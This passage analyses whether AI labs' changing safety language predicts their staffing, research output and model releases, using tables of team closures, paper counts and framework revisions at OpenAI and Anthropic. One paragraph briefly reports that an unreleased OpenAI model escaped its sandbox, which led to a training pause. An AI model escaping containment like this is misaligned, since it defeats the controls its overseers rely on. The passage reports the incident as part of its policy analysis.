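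These promises were useful for prediction because the executives specified what their labs would do, so outsiders didn't have to guess what "pacing" implied for a lab's organization. An evaluator who never got a building pass could also have complained publicly. The Superalignment pledge was specific too, but it left the calculation undefined and set no yearly target, and only insiders could see how many chips the team received.

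### The dismissals of October 2026

Between Altman's promise and those agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It announced on October 9 that they had committed a "breach of trust" by violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say exactly what the three had done.

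The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced models monitorable, and the three say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

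The three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors. OpenAI announced its first agreements to do so about a month later, so the dismissals did not mean it had abandoned the plan.

If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals show little about how much it values safety, but if the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for safety work less than a month after Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable. Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right, because the messages and documents that would settle it are the ones OpenAI considers sensitive. In either case, Altman's graver language in September gave no indication that the dismissals would follow.

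### Which came first?

The table lists these cases in order. "Wording" in the third column means only that the wording changed first, not that it caused what followed.

| Wording change | Organizational change | Which came first | Likely common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI warns of existential risk, February–May 2023 | Superalignment team and computing pledge, July 2023 | Wording | Rapid progress after ChatGPT |
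| OpenAI's new view of AGI and "severe harm", March–April 2025 | Superalignment closed, May 2024 | Closure | Preference for learning from current models |
| "The Intelligence Age", September 2024 | Mission alignment team created, September 2024; AGI Readiness closed, October 2024 | Wording, by days and by a month | Departures and plans to restructure |
| "Safely" removed from tax form, November 2025 | Superalignment and AGI Readiness closed, 2024 | Closures | Perhaps commercial pressure |
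| "Safely" removed, November 2025 | Mission alignment team closed by February 2026 | Wording | Restructuring |
| "Safely" removed, November 2025 | Research grant and $1 billion plan, February–March 2026 | Wording | Restructuring |
| Anthropic's graver definition, February 2026 | Anthropic Institute, March 2026 | Wording | More capable models |
| Anthropic's warning about loss of control, June 2026 | Anthropic Institute, March 2026 | Institute | More capable models |
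| OpenAI returns to "catastrophic risk", June 2026 | Reported breakup of Preparedness, July 2026 (OpenAI denies it) | Wording | Planned share sale |
| Calls for pacing, September 2026 | Three dismissals at OpenAI, October 2026 | Wording | Inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion |
| Calls for pacing, September 2026 | Outside assessors, October–November 2026 | Wording | Hugging Face intrusion |

Milder wording appeared within about six months before three of the four closures, counting Altman's remark of November 2023. This is weak evidence that wording gives warning of a closure, because OpenAI publishes so much that most six-month periods contain both milder and stronger wording. In November 2025, for example, Altman signed the tax form without "safely", and OpenAI also published its warning about superintelligent systems. Someone using these documents to predict the company's conduct would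 have expected less caution after reading the form and more after reading the warning.

Some wording changes did not precede any obvious change in safety funding or teams. OpenAI's adoption of "severe harm" in April 2025 was one of its most conspicuous revisions, but none of the closures in the table came in the six months after it.

### Staff, spending and research papers

Cases like these can show that a team closed, but not whether a lab was doing less safety work overall. Judging that would take regular figures on staff, money and computing power, and the labs hardly publish any. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical employees worked mainly on safety research, only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Its team handles immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions, rather than long-term research on controlling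 advanced AI.

OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects, including Preparedness, but gave no headcount. Anthropic listed several teams, including alignment science and interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. A lab that gives no headcount could halve a team and still give the same answer a year later.

Safety spending is just as hard to trace. OpenAI's tax form reports the expenses of its nonprofit, which had one employee in 2024 and paid $14,076 in salaries and benefits. OpenAI's safety researchers work for the businesses the nonprofit controls, and their budgets aren't in the form.

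Grants to outside researchers are easier to find than internal safety spending. The Future of Life Institute lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. It also lists free model access that OpenAI and Anthropic give to outside researchers, usually worth up to about $1,000 per project. It found no dedicated grant program for outside safety research at Meta or xAI. These sums are a poor guide to internal spending, which could be hundreds of times larger.

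Published research is the only measure that covers several labs and years. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the labs' conduct at AI Lab Watch, compiled a list of work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, and the institute extended it. The list leaves out system cards and research on making models more capable.

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
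|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's output of such papers doesn't follow its language. It published two in 2023, when it wrote about extinction, and twelve in 2024, when it closed two teams and Altman's essays became more cheerful. Research takes months to appear, so some of the 2024 papers probably came from work that began under Superalignment. A cut in staff could take a year or more to lower the count.

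The count also gives the same weight to a short evaluation and a two-year project, and it leaves out any useful findings a lab doesn't publish. OpenAI's fall from twelve papers to nine is too small to mean much. It would publish twelve again in 2026 if it kept up its pace from the first five months of the year.

The wider field grew much faster. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that the share about safety rose from 0.5 percent (about 35 papers) in 2020 to 6.4 percent (about 1,290) in 2025. The three leading labs together had 22 papers on the institute's list in 2023 and 38 in 2025. The two collections define safety papers differently, and labs often publish on their own websites instead of at conferences, so comparing the counts can't establish the labs' share of the field. The comparison does suggest that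 a lab with steady output was contributing a shrinking part of it.

Across labs, too, there is no simple link between how gravely they warn and how much research they publish. Anthropic often warns about catastrophe and has published the most. Musk has called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, but xAI has no papers on the list, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Meta has nine papers on the list, although its leaders mostly dismissed the idea that AI is an existential threat.

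## Do changes in wording precede changes in how models are released?

The rules in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks have predicted fairly well how the labs handled particular models, but revisions to those rules have predicted it poorly. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but in April it withheld its most capable model from the general public. OpenAI paused training in August, weeks before Sam Altman publicly agreed that the labs needed to slow down.

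### From threshold to safeguard

Anthropic calls the rules in its original policy conditional, or if-then, commitments. If a model crossed a threshold, it needed stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic defined the safeguards for its first few levels in detail but left the higher levels mostly undefined because it could not yet tell what models several generations away would need.

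If tests suggested that a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to tighten its security and add filters that screen both requests and answers before releasing the model. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

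The lab decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and it can rewrite the rule before making either decision. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the policy's stronger safeguards. The earlier version did not require the stronger security to stop theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders.

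According to its change log, Anthropic thought the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. That is a reasonable argument, but Anthropic made the standard easier to meet just before it had to meet it. This is the clearest case of a change in wording shortly before a release, yet it would have misled anyone who used it as a forecast, because the edit loosened a rule and the model was then released with stronger protection than any earlier Claude model had.

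### What replaced Anthropic's promise to pause

When Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, it argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests had turned out to be too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments that a model was dangerous, politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". In a shorter explanation to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost,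 Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry. An appendix still contains promises to delay development and release, but only in two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
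- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers what may be the most likely situation, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless. Both also depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic defines as crossing its threshold for automated AI research. The company's main remaining promises to delay therefore depend on its own judgment, which outsiders have already disputed in the case of Claude Fable 5.2.

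Anthropic softened the change slightly in April by adding that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. By July, in version 3.4, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic called the April edit a clarification rather than a substantive change, which is accurate, since a company that promises to consider pausing can still decide against it.

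In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Many now expected the company to make some effort, "but nothing that would much interfere with business plans".

Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what it had promised. The policy had always allowed for revisions, and Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels. But a promise to pause is useful to outsiders mainly because it still binds the company when pausing would put it at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when it foresaw that disadvantage.

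### What if a rival is less careful?

In April 2025, OpenAI had already made its rules partly conditional on what its rivals did. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

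OpenAI presented the clause as a response to shifts among the leading developers, and Fortune reported that it drew criticism. The danger is a chain reaction in which one lab releases a model with no safeguards, OpenAI weakens its own without removing them, and a third lab with a similar clause then cites OpenAI. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI would itself judge whether it had met that condition. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any adjustment under the clause, so there is no release to test it against.

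Google DeepMind had included a similar condition two months earlier, in its February 2025 framework. It wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some safeguards do society little good unless every lab with equally capable models applies them, and Anthropic gave a similar reason a year later.

Conditions like these can also raise standards. Anthropic's appendix requires it to match careful competitors, so if the others could all show that their models were safe, Anthropic would have to delay until it could do the same. But each lab can wait for the others to go first.

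### Four releases

The table compares four releases with the rules that applied to them.

| Release | What the lab's framework required | What the lab did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could show the model was below the weapons threshold | Applied them |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Weapons safeguards, but nothing specific to cyberattacks | Gave access only to selected organizations |
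| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | As for Mythos Preview | Released it to everyone, with a weaker model handling sensitive cybersecurity requests |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, both during development and before release | Rated it Critical for cybersecurity and released it broadly |

Opus 4 is the best evidence that a threshold can affect a release. Anthropic says the need to comply pushed it to develop more accurate filters, and that other companies later adopted similar ones. But Anthropic overlooked a gap in the filters for eleven months, and someone who checked only whether it had switched on the promised safeguards would have missed it too.

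Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability, so that they could use it to secure their own software first. Its policy cannot have required this, because it had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic made the decision about six weeks after it dropped the promise to pause, a change in wording that would have led outsiders to expect looser releases. The decision also counts against the forecast that the company would do nothing to interfere with its business, because Anthropic gave up sales of its most capable model.

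Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, on June 9, five days after warning in *When AI builds itself* that people might lose control of AI systems. The Next Web reported that the model's safeguards sent sensitive requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It saw the labs' product launches and planned share sales as their real commitments, unlike their warnings, which it said required no sacrifice. The June warning did not lead to a more restricted release than the one in April. But Anthropic had spent the two months between the releases preparing safeguards, and the warning was mostly about AI research rather than hacking.

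The word "Critical" could also mislead someone trying to predict a release, because it sounds like a reason to stop. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI may release either if it judges the safeguards sufficient. Astra might also have passed the 2023 rule, which counted the risk left after safeguards, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's change of wording 17 months before the release made the release possible.

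OpenAI slowed down before it released Astra. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) added that OpenAI was slowing both the development and release of new models. An incident rather than a threshold prompted the pause, and OpenAI was releasing its most capable model within weeks.

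### After the calls to slow down

Anthropic kept the one promise it made unilaterally in September, which was to admit outside evaluators. Franzen pointed out at the time that this promise did not commit Anthropic to pausing development or slowing its own training runs. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, describes the other two steps of Dario Amodei's plan as a request to everyone else.

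Neither lab stopped releasing models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 about three months after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 about two months after that, in November. By the middle of November, OpenAI had followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. The gaps between releases show no slowdown, although the updates differed in size and Amodei had not promised to space them out.

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had raised with OpenAI's staff that autumn the idea of a joint voluntary pause. The company had also temporarily closed its $200 subscription to new customers, not out of restraint but only because Astra's popularity had left the company short of computing power.

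On November 30, eleven weeks after his first essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The delay could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months. The headline refers to a release, but Anthropic postponed training.

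Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. He also wants governments to be able to block "the training or deployment of models" that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That power would restore something close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but would bind every lab.

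*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and Greg Brockman published the same day, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

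The order differed between the two labs. At Anthropic, the call to slow down came before the delay. At OpenAI, the pause that Heath reported in August came before Altman's call for pacing in September, although OpenAI had been asking since November 2025 whether the field should slow down. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) dates what seems to be the same pause to September, which would obscure that it came before Altman's call.

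Amodei said that no security incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, but the company was under heavy pressure by then. Nolan reports that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. This pressure could have led to both the essay and the delay.

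Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds Anthropic's record mixed. He says the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts its interests, and that in some cases it had less choice than it appeared to have. He supports much of the legislation Amodei proposes, but thinks the standards Anthropic sets for the industry are still "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

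The cost of the delay is also hard to estimate. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, so the share price gives no sign that investors saw the delay as a sacrifice. They may have thought that a safer model would be worth more or that six weeks hardly mattered, or they may have been reacting to something else.

### What would count as slower?

Amodei called for slowing the pace at which labs improve their models' abilities, so the number of public releases is a poor measure of whether labs have slowed down. A lab could hold a model back from customers while using it internally to build the next one, or keep releasing small updates while it delayed a much larger model. The delay Anthropic announced in November would not affect its releases until well into 2027.

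Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". To judge that description, suppose a lab needs 26 weeks and the previous model's help to build each new model.

| Measure | Days per model | Fall in pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 182 | – |
| One six-week delay | 224, once | 19 percent, for one model |
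| 14-day wait every time | 196 | 7 percent |
| 60-day wait every time | 242 | 25 percent |
| 90-day wait every time | 272 | 33 percent |

The single delay initially slows the lab more than the 14-day wait does, but the lab then returns to its old pace. The wait has a lasting effect, though it would slow the lab by less than the table suggests, because researchers could keep working with the older model in the meantime.

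A waiting period has more effect as AI speeds up research. If the lab could build a model in 30 days, a 14-day wait would cut its pace by about a third. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year however fast the work became, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. Amodei presents the wait as a first step towards a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, but a 14-day wait sets that limit very high.

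Outsiders also need a baseline. The public learned of the November start date and its postponement from the same essay, so nobody without inside access could check that Anthropic had planned to start then. A claimed delay would be more convincing if the lab gave its schedule to the embedded evaluators in advance and they later confirmed that it had slipped. The evaluators could also run the same difficult tests on each new internal model. If scores rose more slowly than before, even though the lab had as much computing power and as many staff, it would have slowed down in the sense Amodei meant.

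### Have the labs kept earlier promises?

Wang and colleagues' scoring of companies on their White House promises is still the most detailed attempt to find out whether changes in wording precede changes in how models are released. OpenAI scored highest, ahead of Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7, and Apple came last with 13.3.

Results also varied widely by promise. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, at 92.2 percent, but half of them had nothing to label because they make no such models. They did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero, though some may have withheld details to avoid helping thieves. The paper gives the average for weight protection as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, and only the lower figure fits the individual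 company scores it reports.

Some of the promises concerned testing before release. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk the White House listed. They were also the only two to show that they shared information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

Safety frameworks are harder to score than the White House promises because much of their language is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates twelve companies' texts on 65 weighted criteria. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score only 54 percent, three times the median. The paper concludes that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what companies will decide or to tell whether they have kept their word. This limits how well anyone can forecast releases from a framework, even by tracking its revisions.

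Independent checks were rare before the evaluators arrived. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no mechanism existed to confirm that companies' safety claims were accurate. A month later, Bengio and colleagues found that there were still no standardized outside audits of whether developers followed their frameworks.

Most of the evidence comes from the labs. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and admitted to several small lapses. For example, it had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, so the late tests would have been well within the new limit.

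Counting kept promises can also reward a lab for promising less. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had already met two of the goals it had published with version 3.0 of its policy: launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Version 3.0 had dropped the promise to pause, which would have been far harder to keep.
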